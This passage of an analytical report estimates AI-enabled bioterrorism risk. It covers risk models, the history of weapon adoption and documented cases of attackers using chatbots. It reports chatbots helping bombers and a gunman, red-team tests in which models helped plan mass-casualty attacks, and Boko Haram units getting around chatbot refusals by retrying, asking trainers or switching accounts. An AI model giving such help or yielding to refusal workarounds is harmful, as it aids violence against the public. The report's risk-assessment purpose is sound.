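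| Deaths per year, reviewers | 2,000 [100 to 68,000] | 8,000 [550 to 250,000] |

The brackets give 90 percent ranges. Active Site's trial did not find a ten-point gain with mid-2025 models, so at that time the second column described a possible future. In a further scenario, AI also helps identify more dangerous viruses. The yearly chance then rises only to 1.3 percent, but deaths rise to 52,000, mainly because each epidemic kills more people.

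The reviewers, six experts and five superforecasters, gave medians close to Righetti's, but they had first read a draft with his estimates and reasoning, so the agreement is weak confirmation. For the same input, reviewers sometimes gave 90 percent ranges that did not overlap. The larger survey by Williams and colleagues is a more independent check, since most of its participants had not seen the model. Its median baseline was 0.3 percent. Righetti suggests that his figure is lower partly because he leaves out laboratory accidents.

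### Which inputs drive the answer

Biology PhDs are fewer than one in 1,000 of the people in the model, but they account for about 70 percent of the baseline chance of an attack. The result depends heavily on how many of them would want to cause an epidemic. The 90 percent range for the chance of an attack by a PhD runs from 0.02 to 6 percent a year, a factor of 300. If we knew exactly how many would want to in a given year, the range would narrow to about thirtyfold because their numbers and skills would still be uncertain. The chance of an exceptionally severe epidemic adds another large uncertainty to the estimate of deaths.

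Multiplying the central figures suggests that science graduates would account for about 60 percent of attacks once AI passes the thresholds, a much larger share than before. The number of capable people rises elevenfold, but the risk rises only sevenfold, because most of the newly capable people come from groups with lower intent.

Part of that sevenfold increase comes from an assumption about motives. Righetti doubles yearly intent for everyone except biology PhDs because people may be more willing to try something that looks feasible. The central figures give about a 1.1 percent chance of an epidemic with this doubling and 0.7 percent without it. The threshold for attack planning has no separate effect on the operational success rates, because he assumes that AI's help with planning offsets the lower natural ability of the people who now reach that stage.

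He also raised two inputs for science graduates, first separately and then together. Raising their laboratory success to 10 percent left the median below 10,000 deaths a year, and raising their rate of intent to one per million left it below 33,000. Raising both took it above 100,000. A laboratory trial can measure only laboratory success, so even a perfect trial would leave much of the risk unknown.

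### Attackers who adapt

The strongest criticism of such models is of a computer model of the risk from 28 biological agents, which the US Department of Homeland Security completed in 2006. The department commissioned a review of it from the National Research Council, which advises the government on science. *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008) identified mathematical mistakes, needless complexity and models with "fidelity far exceeding existing data". It recommended that nobody use the department's model for decisions until the department had corrected it.

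The National Research Council's main objection was to how the model handled terrorists' choices. Experts had assigned a probability to each choice, as they might for an earthquake, but terrorists watch what defenders do and change their plans. The Council argued that the probability of a given attack should be derived from an analysis of the attackers' aims and options, not from an expert's guess. It also thought that all of the model's assumptions would change after a first attack. *Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (Parnell, Borio and colleagues, 2008) repeated the criticism that the model had failed to treat terrorists as intelligent adversaries.

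Brown and Cox (2011) show in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* how a forecast can make itself wrong. Suppose experts rank five possible attacks by likelihood, and an attacker who sees the list avoids the top two because defenders will expect them. The attacks ranked most likely then have no chance of happening, however carefully the experts worked. Another attacker might pick whichever attack the experts rated most likely to succeed. A random ranking would have predicted his choice just as well, because he would have followed that ranking too.

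Secrecy does not solve the problem, because attackers can also learn things that defenders don't know. In another example from Brown and Cox, attack A has a 30 percent chance of success and attack B a 60 percent chance. Either would kill a million people if it succeeded. Defenders can cut the deaths from one attack to 100,000, or from both to 200,000. B looks like the attacker's obvious choice, so a standard analysis recommends defending only against B.

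But suppose the attacker can find out in advance whether B will work. He uses B if it will and switches to A if it won't. Defending only against B then saves an average of 540,000 lives:

0.6 × 900,000 = 540,000

Defending against both saves 576,000:

0.6 × 800,000 + 0.4 × 0.3 × 800,000 = 576,000

The original probabilities were correct but led the defenders to the worse decision. Replying to a supporter of the standard method, Brown and Cox wrote that asking analysts to allow for terrorists' knowledge may be "worse than useless" when the terrorists know things the analysts do not.

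Righetti's model also uses a judgment for yearly intent, which these critics disliked, but the objection matters less for his purpose. The government used its model to rank agents and guide spending on defences, so it needed to know which attack a terrorist would choose. Righetti asks how much total risk would rise if AI made one kind of attack easier. The answer depends less on attackers switching between targets or agents than on people taking up or abandoning biological weapons altogether.

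His model allows for that movement only through the doubling of intent. Information could also deter people. If the attacker in the example could check both options, 28 percent of the time he would find that neither worked and would not attack. An AI system might prevent an attempt by correctly telling a novice that his plan would fail, or encourage one by finding a workable plan. The model has no separate term for either effect.

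Righetti cites both criticisms and replies that numbers should accompany a qualitative account of the threat but cannot replace it. He adds that a simple model lets critics see and change each assumption. He asked reviewers for an overall judgment as well as estimates of the inputs, so they could depart from the model's result. He also suggests that later work could link intent to the chance of success. These replies make the assumptions easier to challenge, but a model of how attackers decide is still missing.

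### How precise the estimate can be

Righetti's six inputs are much easier to inspect than the government's model, which had at least 16 stages. The government's model also had the fault of reporting only relative risks. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation complained that the government's assessment gave no indication of how worrying bioterrorism was compared with other threats. Righetti instead estimates 2,000 deaths a year, which readers can compare with the toll from other dangers, though only roughly because the range around the estimate is wide.

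Multiplying the probabilities of many stages can also make a risk look too small. People who estimate each stage on its own may forget that someone who passed the earlier stages is unusually able. Righetti warned his reviewers about this error and adjusted his estimate of operational success to reduce it. Using medians also biases the headline figures downward.

For the government's model, experts gave a range of probabilities at each stage, but the National Research Council noted that using only the average of each range would have left the analysis unchanged. By the same logic, someone unsure whether the yearly chance of an epidemic is 0.02 percent or 1.4 percent should act on the mean of the possibilities. If the results are roughly lognormal, the mean is about 0.35 percent at baseline and 2.6 percent with AI, each more than twice the published median.

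The ratio between the two scenarios is more reliable than the estimate for either one. Cutting intent to a sixth for all three groups would lower both estimates but leave the sevenfold increase unchanged, and removing the assumed doubling of intent would reduce the increase to between fourfold and fivefold. The individual estimates matter when a company or government compares the risk with a fixed limit. Righetti values the 12,000 additional deaths a year at about $100 billion and concludes that they would meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm, which requires thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. With intent at a sixth of his figure, there would be about 2,000 additional deaths a year, valued at less than $20 billion. That would only just meet the threshold for deaths and fall far short of the one for damage.

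## How quickly have attackers adopted other weapons that became easier to obtain?

In Righetti's model, most people's yearly intent to cause an epidemic doubles once AI makes one look feasible. We can't test this assumption against the record of bioterrorism, because the record includes no period in which such an attack became easy. Dynamite, assault rifles, small drones and AI hacking tools did spread from specialists to much larger groups of people, so we can use them as an alternative reference class for what happens when weapons become easier to obtain.

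The political scientist Audrey Kurth Cronin studied the first two in *Power to the People* (2020). She separates closed technologies, which governments restrict (nuclear weapons, for example), from open ones, which people can buy, copy and put to new uses.

### Dynamite and the Kalashnikov

Alfred Nobel invented dynamite in 1867, and railway builders and miners became its main customers. In 1881 Russian revolutionaries used it to assassinate Tsar Alexander II, which Hammes (2020) calls an early use in *Terror and Technology From Dynamite to Drones*, a review of Cronin's book. The first attack therefore came at most 14 years after the invention. Anarchists later carried out hundreds of bombings around the world, and by 1908 The New York Times was reporting one a month in Chicago alone.

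Hammes also reports 216 bombings by anarchists and unionists in the United States between 1867 and 1934, or about three a year. Chicago's 12 a year is four times that national average. The newspaper presumably also counted bombings with private motives, so ordinary criminals may have taken up dynamite more eagerly than people with a cause.

Dynamite made bombings common, but none that Hammes mentions killed close to 1,000 people. The deadliest, on Wall Street in 1920, killed at least 30 and wounded more than 300.

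*Roundtable XII-14* (Law, Avant and colleagues, 2021), a collection of reviews with a reply from Cronin, explains why dynamite spread so fast. Competitors copied it, producing as many as 125 varieties, and governments hesitated to restrict something that industry wanted. Cronin found that the vast majority of 1,291 reported bombings were within 150 miles of an explosives factory. That suggests local supply mattered, although factories also tended to be near mines and cities, where bombers would have been active anyway. Hammes credits regulation with reducing bombings in Europe, while bombings continued in the less regulated United States.

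The Soviet army adopted the Kalashnikov rifle in 1948 and kept it secret, refusing to supply it even to North Korea during the Korean War. In 1956 newspapers around the world printed a photograph of an insurgent holding one during the Hungarian uprising. State control therefore kept the rifle from insurgents for about eight years, and it spread rapidly once Soviet allies began making it. Rebels won 34.9 percent of their wars against governments between 1900 and 1949, and 55 percent after 1950. Cronin warns that the rifle was only one of the reasons for this increase, and the end of colonial rule must have been another.

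### Drones and printed guns

In 2011 US authorities charged a Massachusetts man with plotting to bomb the Pentagon using a remote-controlled plane. According to Hammes, separatists in Ukraine used small drones to attack four ammunition depots from 2015 to 2017, destroying hundreds of thousands of tons of ammunition. In 2017 the Islamic State flew 70 drone missions in 24 hours and almost stopped the Iraqi army from moving.

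The delay from first attempt to heavy use was about six years if the 2011 plot counts as the start, and two if the depot attacks do. But hobbyists had been flying radio-controlled planes for decades before 2011, and the delay is much longer if measured from when they began. Attackers ignored the planes and took up drones, presumably because drones were easier to fly and aim. The heaviest users were also armed forces fighting a war, with time to practise and daily targets, so the two-year figure is weak evidence about lone attackers.

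Printed firearms are harder to use as a comparison. Cronin includes 3D printing among the technologies that extend terrorists' reach, but neither Hammes nor the roundtable reports a first attack or a death toll for printed guns, so we can't tell from them how long attackers took to adopt the weapon. Even a good count of attacks would be hard to interpret, because someone who used a printed gun might otherwise have used a factory-made one. Printing is more likely to add attacks where guns are hard to buy. Someone who wants to start an epidemic has no ordinary substitute for a biological weapon, so any attack that AI made possible would probably be additional.

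### AI-assisted cyberattacks

Attackers have adopted AI-assisted hacking more recently and faster than any other weapon in this class. On 24 November 2026, officials at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). The attackers were using software designed to test an organisation's defences, together with cheap open models or illegally resold access to other models.

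The agency recognised the rise only some time after it began. Three weeks earlier, Martin (2026) had reported in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that experts were seeing a surge in newly discovered software flaws but no matching rise in their exploitation. If a cyber agency that constantly receives reports from victims can be weeks behind, researchers who compile terrorism databases from news articles are likely to be much further behind.

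Of the 16 security, technology and insurance firms that Reuters asked about October, most reported large increases in breaches, many of them between 30 and 100 percent (Claims Journal, *Overwhelmed Cyber Firms Turn Away Hack Victims as AI-Powered Attacks Surge*, 2026). The Israeli firm Sygnia said attacks had tripled from a year earlier. But Sophos and Huntress saw no change in the number of incidents, and Rapid7 said severe incidents had stayed level, although its count rose 41 percent.

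These figures don't separate attacks that used AI from those that didn't. Requests for help are also a poor measure, because victims may be counted more than once. Sygnia turned away as many victims on one day in October as it had from January to June, and those victims presumably called other firms. A real increase still seems very likely, because so many firms and the NCSC report the same thing. Its size is less certain, and it seems to consist more of minor intrusions than of serious ones.

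The delay again depends on the starting point. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, nearly four years before the marked rise, but early chatbots could not run an attack by themselves. The rise came about two months after July 2026, when Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026) described a ransomware attack in which an AI agent rewrote its own attack code in 31 seconds and carried on. The attack was also clumsy. The agent may have invented the bitcoin address for the ransom, and the victim could not have recovered the data.

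The later starting point is probably better for forecasting biological attacks, because it marks when AI can help with the steps where people fail. That may be years after a model's release.

### Why biology would probably be slower

Hackers get fast feedback. Their software either gets into a system or does not, and an AI agent can try something else within seconds. Eric Loui of the security company CrowdStrike told a conference about an attack on a healthcare organisation in Argentina in which an agent with very basic instructions found and exploited a flaw within 90 minutes. Olvera's interviewees noted that a novice in a laboratory may wait weeks to find out whether an experiment worked.

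Hackers can also retry easily. Loui said that attackers whose first session with a model fails can start a new one. A failed laboratory procedure, by contrast, uses up materials and time, and ordering more supplies gives somebody another chance to notice.

Hacking can also make a lot of money, whereas nobody is likely to make a living from epidemics. Hackers stole $6 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance on a single day in October 2026. Hacking therefore had many experienced offenders before AI arrived, and CrowdStrike is tracking dozens of groups that increasingly leave decisions to AI agents. NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) judges AI unlikely to change what hostile actors want, but highly likely to make them faster and more efficient. This has a large effect in hacking because there are thousands of existing offenders. Hardly anyone uses biological weapons, so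 most of the increase in biological attacks would have to come from new people.

The cyber evidence is weakest on that point. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports the NCSC's view that none of the exploited weaknesses were new and that the tools gave attackers no capability a typical attacker would have lacked. AI seems mainly to have made familiar attacks cheaper and more persistent. A security specialist quoted by Axios thought that someone with no ransomware skills could repeat the July attack, but nobody has counted how many of the autumn's attackers were novices.

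An increase in biological attacks would also be much harder to see. Suppose a security firm normally handles 100 incidents a month. By chance alone, the Poisson model says, the number will typically vary by about 10, the square root of 100. A rise of 40 percent, roughly what Rapid7 reported, is four times the usual variation and stands out within a month. The Maryland database has 28 biological attacks or attempted attacks in 35 years, or 0.8 a year, so a rise of 40 percent would add 0.32 a year. The number of years T before the extra attacks reached four times the usual variation is given by

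0.32 × T = 4 × √(0.8 × T)

which makes T about 125 years. A tenfold rise would be obvious within a year or so, provided that researchers learned of the attacks. But an increase of the size that overwhelmed security firms in October could happen in biology without anyone being able to detect it from the number of attacks.

### What makes attackers adopt a weapon

According to Cronin, attackers look for weapons that are accessible, cheap, simple, easy to carry and hide, and effective. It also helps if the weapons work in many settings, combine well with other technologies and have symbolic force. Nobody appears to have tested this list on a sample of weapons that includes failures, so it is more useful as a checklist than as a formula.

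In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, a July 2026 brief from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, Daniel Byman and V. S. Subrahmanian write that terrorists are usually conservative and value reliability, because a bomb that fails to explode wastes scarce resources and can expose the whole group. Guns and several kinds of bomb accounted for over 80 percent of terrorist attacks in the past decade. Byman and Subrahmanian call terrorists "capable adopters" who wait until a technology is commercially available, widespread or proven by somebody else. They expect AI to make low-level attackers modestly more competent, with no dramatic increase in sophisticated attacks.

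Three scholars at Coventry University reached a similar but more sceptical conclusion two months earlier. They argued that terrorists rarely work at the frontier of knowledge and prefer tools that are cheap, accessible, reliable and easy to adapt. The Provisional IRA, for example, found that a cheap timer sold to remind drivers about parking meters worked well in bombs. Both assessments rely on the difficulty of making unconventional weapons, which the Coventry scholars think largely explains why attacks with such weapons have been so rare.

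Attackers' preference for easy weapons is reassuring only while biological weapons remain hard to make. Dynamite went from a new chemical product to an everyday one within a few decades. If AI made the laboratory work routine, attackers' habit of choosing easy, familiar weapons would be less of an obstacle to bioterrorism.

Better tools would do less to change the fact that an epidemic is poorly suited to most terrorists' aims, though Byman and Subrahmanian make the usual exception for cults and nihilistic individuals.

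Visible success also affects how quickly attackers adopt a weapon. Hammes describes a feedback loop in which spectacular bombings drew people to anarchism, and the new recruits carried out more bombings and improved the methods. No terrorist has yet had a comparable success with a contagious agent. If one did, the number of attempts could rise quickly even if the technology stayed the same. But adopting a new weapon does not guarantee success. Clara Broekaert and Colin Clarke note in an article for the Hudson Institute that innovation need not make a terrorist group any more effective.

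### Technologies that attackers ignored

Dynamite and the Kalashnikov are famous partly because attackers adopted them. In the roundtable, Deborah Avant wondered why Cronin had chosen these two innovations and not others, such as other small arms, but called this merely a quibble. That is fair for a book about how weapons spread, but the choice is a serious problem for estimating a base rate, because a list of adopted weapons makes adoption look inevitable.

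Cyberterrorism is the best counterexample. President Obama warned in 2009 that terrorists could attack with "a few key strokes", and criminals have had cheap hacking tools ever since. Yet by May 2026, nobody could confidently attribute any destructive cyberattack to a terrorist organisation. Criminals and terrorists had access to much the same technology, but only criminals used it heavily, perhaps because terrorists found that bombs cause more fear for less work.

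Driving into a crowd takes almost no skill or money. An Islamic State supporter killed 14 people this way with a truck in New Orleans on New Year's Day 2025. Yet cars were common for most of a century before terrorists regularly used them as weapons, so lack of access can't explain the delay. Few people seem to have thought of the method, or taken it seriously, until others had shown that it worked.

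### The range of delays and increases

| Technology | Possible starting points | Use by attackers | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamite | Invention in 1867 | Assassination of the tsar in 1881, frequent bombings by about 1900 | Up to 14 years to the first attack, about 30 to regular use |
| Kalashnikov | Soviet adoption in 1948 | In insurgents' hands by 1956 | 8 years, under state control |
| Small drones | Plot in 2011 or depot attacks from 2015 | Up to 70 missions a day in 2017 | 2 to 6 years |
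| AI hacking tools | ChatGPT in 2022 or the July 2026 ransomware attack | Marked rise from September 2026 | 2 months to nearly 4 years |
| Vehicles driven into crowds | Mass car ownership | Regular use only in recent years | Most of a century |
| Destructive cyberattacks by terrorists | Obama's warning in 2009 | None confirmed by May 2026 | At least 17 years |

Judging by these cases, attackers could take anywhere from a couple of months to several decades to adopt a weapon that has become easier to obtain, or might never adopt it. The fastest adopters were groups that were already attacking constantly and could see at once whether a new weapon worked. An epidemic weapon has more in common with the slower cases, but unlike any of them, it could cause a catastrophe with a single use.

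The size of the increase is just as uncertain. Security firms' counts of incidents in October range from no change to a tripling. Righetti's doubling of intent falls within that range, but the firms counted breaches. Breaches rise when attackers try more often and also when more of their attempts succeed, so the counts can't show how much of the increase came from greater willingness to attack.

Including the ignored technologies changes a forecast considerably. Suppose a forecaster assumes that attackers will eventually adopt a newly accessible weapon, and that there is a 50 percent chance of a first attack within five years. If the chance is steady over time, the probability of an attack within two years is

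1 − 0.5^(2/5) = 24%

If she instead thinks attackers adopt only half of such weapons, the figure falls to 12 percent. These inputs are invented, because nobody has a complete list of the weapons attackers could have adopted.

Under the same assumptions, she would learn little from a short period without attacks. After two years, her probability that attackers will ever adopt the weapon should fall only from 50 to 43 percent, because a two-year delay would be common even for a weapon they were going to use. After ten years, it should be down to 20 percent.

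## What does attackers' documented use of chatbots show?

Attackers adopted chatbots faster than they adopted dynamite or the Kalashnikov. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and by January 2025 an American bomber had used it to prepare an attack. Police and prosecutors have since linked chatbots to other bombings and to shootings. None of the known cases involves a pathogen, but two involve toxins: an unfinished ricin plot in India and an alleged plot to poison a man in North Carolina.

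The record therefore still contains no AI-assisted attempt to cause an epidemic. But the cases can help a forecaster judge whether attackers are willing to rely on chatbots, and whether the chatbots' answers let them do anything they could not have done before.

### Bombings and shootings

On New Year's Day 2025, Matthew Livelsberger blew up a Tesla Cybertruck outside the Trump hotel in Las Vegas. He had asked ChatGPT about explosives, ammunition and fireworks law (Michigan Public, 2025). The local sheriff said it was the first case he knew of in the United States in which someone had used ChatGPT to help build a device. But Livelsberger was a highly decorated soldier (Fortune, *Man who exploded Tesla Cybertruck outside Trump hotel used ChatGPT*, 2025), and a search engine could probably have answered the questions that police described.

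Four months later, Guy Bartkus detonated a car bomb at a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, killing himself and injuring others. According to a federal complaint described in iNFOnews.ca's *Man charged with supplying explosive chemicals to bomber*, he had asked an AI chat application how to make the most powerful blast. The Los Angeles Times (2025) reports that an alleged accomplice, Daniel Park, arrived three days after that conversation and stayed for two weeks. Prosecutors say Park supplied large quantities of an explosive ingredient, which he had started buying in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT's release. The published extracts don't show whether the chatbot's answers changed the bomb.

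Bartkus's motive makes his case more relevant to epidemics than the other cases. The US Justice Department says he believed that non-existence is best and that nobody should be born without consenting to it. That is close to the hatred of humanity that Righetti considered a possible motive for starting an epidemic. Bartkus had access to a chatbot and months to prepare, and he chose a bomb. His choice fits the argument that attackers prefer easier weapons. But a chatbot of early 2025 probably couldn't have made a biological attack easy for him, so his choice is weak evidence about what a similar person would do with a chatbot that could.

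Florida authorities disclosed that the gunman in a 2025 shooting at Florida State University had received information from ChatGPT about guns, ammunition, and the time and place that would put the most people at risk (Martin, 2026, *Lawsuit accuses ChatGPT of helping gunman plan FSU mass shooting*). The state opened a criminal investigation. OpenAI replied that the information was widely available from public sources (Michigan Public, 2026, *Florida AG launches criminal investigation into ChatGPT over FSU shooting*). That may be true, since anyone can learn when a campus is busy by spending a day there, but the answers could still have saved the gunman time or made him more confident.

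Indian investigators describe a more technical use. They accuse Jasir Bilal Wani over the November 2025 car bombing at Delhi's Red Fort, which killed 11 people. They say he used ChatGPT to research explosive rockets, a different weapon from the one used in the attack. He allegedly tested his rockets in forests, which suggests that he did not simply trust ChatGPT's answers. Small Wars Journal's *ChatGPT as a Bomb-Making Manual* (2026) summarises the charges.

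### The two toxin cases

The Indian ricin plot led to the arrest of a doctor in Gujarat in November 2025. Indago's *Disrupted ISKP Affiliated Ricin Plot in India* (2025), an assessment compiled from other reports, says he used ChatGPT and search engines to research materials and where to get them, and had detailed instructions from a handler in the Islamic State's Khorasan branch. News On AIR's *NIA chargesheets doctor, 2 others in ISIS-linked bio-terror plot* (2026) reports that India's National Investigation Agency charged him and two others in May 2026, and that the agency also said foreign handlers had guided them.

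*From Lab Expertise to Chat Interface* (Alexe, 2026) treats the 2025 ricin plot as an early example of a plotter using AI to research a toxin. Investigators concluded that the plotter had not yet isolated or weaponised any ricin. Alexe also cites an Indian defence institute's count of more than 40 ricin plots and incidents worldwide since the late 1970s. None caused mass casualties, generally because the perpetrators made crude, impure preparations. The count averages nearly one a year, so one more unfinished plot in 2025 is about what a forecaster would have expected without chatbots.

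The North Carolina case is only an allegation so far. The Patriot KEIB AM 1150's *Man Sues OpenAI Alleging ChatGPT Helped Wife Form Plot To Poison Him* (2026) reports that James Gates of Charlotte is suing OpenAI, claiming that ChatGPT gave his estranged wife step-by-step details for poisoning him. NewsFlix's *Oleander, Rizinus* (2026) names two poisonous plants in its headline. If the claim is true, the case would be a private crime and would not appear in the main Maryland database. It would also be weak evidence about epidemics, because people have poisoned relatives with plants for centuries.

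### Boko Haram's AI units

Much more detailed evidence comes from Nigeria. In July 2026 Antonia Juelich, a researcher at Cambridge, published a study of AI use by the jihadist group Boko Haram, based on 57 interviews with 27 former members. According to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*, which describes the study, both of the group's rival factions had set up specialist units that put questions to chatbots and passed the answers to commanders. Ordinary fighters generally couldn't use the tools themselves.

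Foreign jihadists came to the camps between 2023 and 2025 to train selected commanders, and one session reportedly drew 30 to 50 people. Outside contacts helped the units manage accounts and pay for subscriptions. When a chatbot refused a request, trained users tried to get around the refusal, asked their trainers for help or switched accounts.

The former members said the factions used AI to identify captured equipment, fix weapons, improve explosives, plan attacks and review them afterwards. One recalled an attack in which the group sent 200 fighters and lost 60, and said AI had taught them that 20 were sometimes enough. The factions also used AI to learn how to jump motorcycles. Pearl (2026), in *Report Says 'Hundreds' of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons*, says a good book on motocross would probably have helped with that too.

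Juelich did not measure how much AI improved the group's abilities, and did not claim that it enabled attacks that would otherwise have been impossible. The interviewees may have credited AI with improvements that came from practice, and 27 people who left the group are not a random sample of its members. Still, the factions committed people, laptops and money to this work for years, so they probably found the answers at least somewhat useful.

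The study is good evidence against the idea that terrorists are slow to adopt AI. If the first training sessions took place in 2023, they came at most 14 months after ChatGPT's release. Boko Haram used the same chatbots as everyone else to improve what it was already doing, which is consistent with Byman and Subrahmanian's expectation, in their CSIS brief, that the effects will be "cumulative rather than revolutionary".

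Some former members were open to using mass-casualty weapons, but the group's use of AI remained conventional. This is mildly reassuring, since the factions had trained users and ways around refusals. But they were fighting a war in which an epidemic would have been of little use, and their chatbots were weaker than those of late 2026. It is unclear how much weaker, because sources disagree about when most of the interviews took place. Small Wars Journal's *Is AI Moving From Propaganda to Operations in Terrorist Organizations?* (2026) dates them to 2023 and 2024, while Washington Examiner's *How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence* (2026) dates them to 2025 and 2026. The later dates fit better with accounts of training that continued into 2025.

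### What chatbots answer and who asks

Researchers also pose as attackers to see how chatbots respond. *Guardrails Under Test* reports that when Tech Against Terrorism, a non-profit, tested 27 models in 2026, about a third of the responses gave meaningful help with terrorist activity. US federal investigators posing as members of the public got four leading chatbots to help them plan two mock attacks, a bombing meant to kill many people and an attack on the power grid (Meyer, 2026, *US investigators got AI chatbots to plan mass-casualty, power grid attacks*).

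Such tests show that help is available, but an attacker still has to ask for it, recognise which answers are right and act on them. A test in which investigators obtained a plan does not belong on a list of plots.

According to a Wall Street Journal report that Pearl summarises, OpenAI learned of hundreds of people asking ChatGPT how to make poisons and biological weapons in the summer of 2025. Experts who later reviewed the exchanges judged some of the answers deadly accurate. OpenAI said most of the questions were about poisons.

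Some of the hundreds of people who put such questions to a chatbot were probably curious, writing fiction or testing it, and others may have been thinking of suicide. Nobody has published how many took any further step. The number would be alarming if they were all plotters, because the Maryland database has only about 132 biological events in 35 years. But it shows only that people are willing to ask, which is weaker evidence than an attempt to obtain an agent.

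### Which cases become public

Investigators now find chatbot conversations when they search a suspect's devices, much as they find search histories. One such search showed that Lidderdale, an Ohio man who pleaded guilty to threatening public officials, had discussed his crimes with ChatGPT. The US Justice Department says he asked what charges he could face and what to expect in prison. Nearly 50 of his letters contained white powder that he sometimes described as ricin, according to The Washington Times (2026). There was no ricin, and the published questions would not have helped him make any, but a careless list could still include this as a case involving ricin and AI.

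Part of the recent rise in cases therefore reflects the growing number of users and of police searches. Broekaert and Webber (2025) describe a surge in *AI Use in Terrorist Plots and Attacks Surges in 2025*, but a surge would have appeared in the public record even if AI had made no attack easier.

Requests that a chatbot blocks are much less likely to become public. OpenAI banned Jesse Van Rootselaar's account in June 2025 for violating its usage policy but did not refer her to the police. The ban became news eight months later, after Canadian police alleged that she had killed eight people in the town of Tumbler Ridge (Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026)). Few people would have heard of the ban if there had been no attack. OpenAI also banned the users in the Journal's report without notifying the authorities. It told the Journal that it refers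 such requests to them when it considers the danger credible.

OpenAI has since said that it made over 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026, but Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) notes that the company gave no breakdown. OpenAI plans to publish a Community Safety Report in 2027, according to Constantin's *ChatGPT teen safety* (2026). If that report separated biological requests from other requests, and refused requests from answered ones, it would supply some of the data on intent that JASON recommended collecting in 2009.

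For now, the public cases overrepresent attackers who got answers compared with those who got refusals and gave up, which makes chatbots look more useful to attackers than they are. Other gaps hide real use. *Guardrails Under Test* points out that prosecutions reflect conduct from months or years earlier, and that a model running on a private computer keeps no record a company could check.

### How far one case should move a forecast

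Bayes' rule is the standard way to revise a probability after seeing new evidence. In words:

odds after = odds before × (chance of the evidence if the claim is true ÷ chance of the evidence if it is false)

Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 20 percent chance that chatbots let attackers do things otherwise out of their reach. Her odds are one to four, or 0.25. She then learns that a bomber used a chatbot. More than a billion people use AI, so she would expect many bombers to use it even if it gave them nothing new. She puts the chance of such use at 60 percent if the claim is false and 75 percent if it is true:

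0.25 × (75% ÷ 60%) = 0.31

Odds of 0.31 are a probability of 24 percent, so the case should barely change her mind.

Suppose the police instead find that somebody with no training and no human helper has made a weapon that only specialists had made before. If she thinks this discovery is ten times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false, her odds rise to 2.5, a probability of 71 percent. The numbers are invented, but the comparison shows why it matters so much whether the chatbot enabled something new. None of the documented attackers clearly fits the description of an untrained person working without human help who made such a weapon. Livelsberger was a soldier, Bartkus had an accomplice with a supply of chemicals, and the doctor in Gujarat had a handler's instructions.

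Repeating the first calculation for every known case would be a mistake. Tech Against Terrorism (2026) tracks more than 30 plots and attacks in which AI served as an operational assistant, together linked to over 70 deaths. Multiplying the odds by 1.25 thirty times would raise the forecaster's probability from 20 percent to more than 99 percent. But the tracker lists only cases that involved AI, so she would find AI use in every entry whether or not AI helped.

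The share of all attackers who used AI would be more informative, especially if it were well above the share among similar people who attacked nobody. Thirty cases can't provide that figure. Europol's *EU TE SAT 2026* (2026) counts 45 terrorist attacks and 486 arrests for terrorism-related offences in the European Union in 2025 alone. It also reports that most attacks and plots used relatively simple methods, so any new abilities AI gave attackers had not yet changed the general pattern.

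### The effect on a biological forecast

A forecast of AI-enabled attacks depends partly on the share of would-be attackers who would use AI. The cases, especially Juelich's study, are a good reason to raise estimates of that share. If a forecaster had assumed half and now assumes nine-tenths, the number of extra attacks she expects from AI should rise by a factor of 1.8. Starting from half, it could at most double, because the share can't exceed 100 percent.

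Boko Haram's experience may also justify a small increase in the chance that an attacker plans well and avoids obvious mistakes. The cases give much less reason to raise the chance of laboratory success, because none shows a chatbot helping someone complete biological work. Controlled trials are better evidence on laboratory success. The cases also don't show that biological attacks have become more frequent, since the only toxin plot with a terrorist motive is consistent with the old rate.

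The lack of a biological case is not strong evidence that the danger is small. In *The Terrorism Acts in 2023*, Hall (2025) reviewed how terrorists might exploit generative AI. He knew of only one person who had planned an attack in conversation with a chatbot, a man who took a crossbow to Windsor Castle in 2021 to kill the Queen. Nair reports that Hall acknowledged the absence of AI-enabled attacks "could suggest the whole issue is overblown", but a year later the tracker had more than 30 cases.

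Epidemics would be much rarer than bombings, so a few years without one provide far less evidence about AI's effect. Even if AI had raised the yearly risk of an epidemic started by a lone attacker from Righetti's baseline to his 1 percent on the day OpenAI released ChatGPT, the chance of seeing none in the four years since would be 96 percent, compared with 99 percent at the baseline.

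## How have earlier forecasts fared against the record?

Senators, scientists and online forecasters have been predicting biological attacks for more than 20 years. The deadlines of several well-known forecasts have passed, and no terrorist has carried out a mass-casualty biological attack. How much this counts against a forecast depends on its probability and the exact event it described.

### The Lugar survey

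In late 2004 and early 2005, US Senator Richard Lugar sent a questionnaire to 132 national security experts, and 85 replied. *The Lugar Survey on Proliferation Threats and Responses* (Lugar, 2005) put the combined risk of a nuclear, biological, chemical or radiological attack "as high as 50%" over five years and as high as 70% over ten.

The biological estimates were much lower. Lugar asked for the probability of "a major biological terrorist attack that inflicts numerous fatalities". The median answer was 10 percent over five years and 20 percent over ten, and the averages were 19.7 and 32.6 percent. *Constructing an Elicitation on the Risks of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (Booker, Baxter and Scouras, 2024) found that none of the four kinds of attack had happened since 2005.

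Booker and colleagues could not work out where the 50 and 70 percent came from. But if the four risks were independent, the medians for nuclear, biological, chemical and radiological attacks would combine to

1 − (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.85 × 0.75) = 48% over five years

1 − (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.85 × 0.6) = 67% over ten years

These are close enough to suggest where the headline figures came from, although Lugar warned that the risks were not independent and should not be combined by formula. If one capable terrorist group could carry out several kinds of attack, the combined risk would be lower than if the risks were independent.

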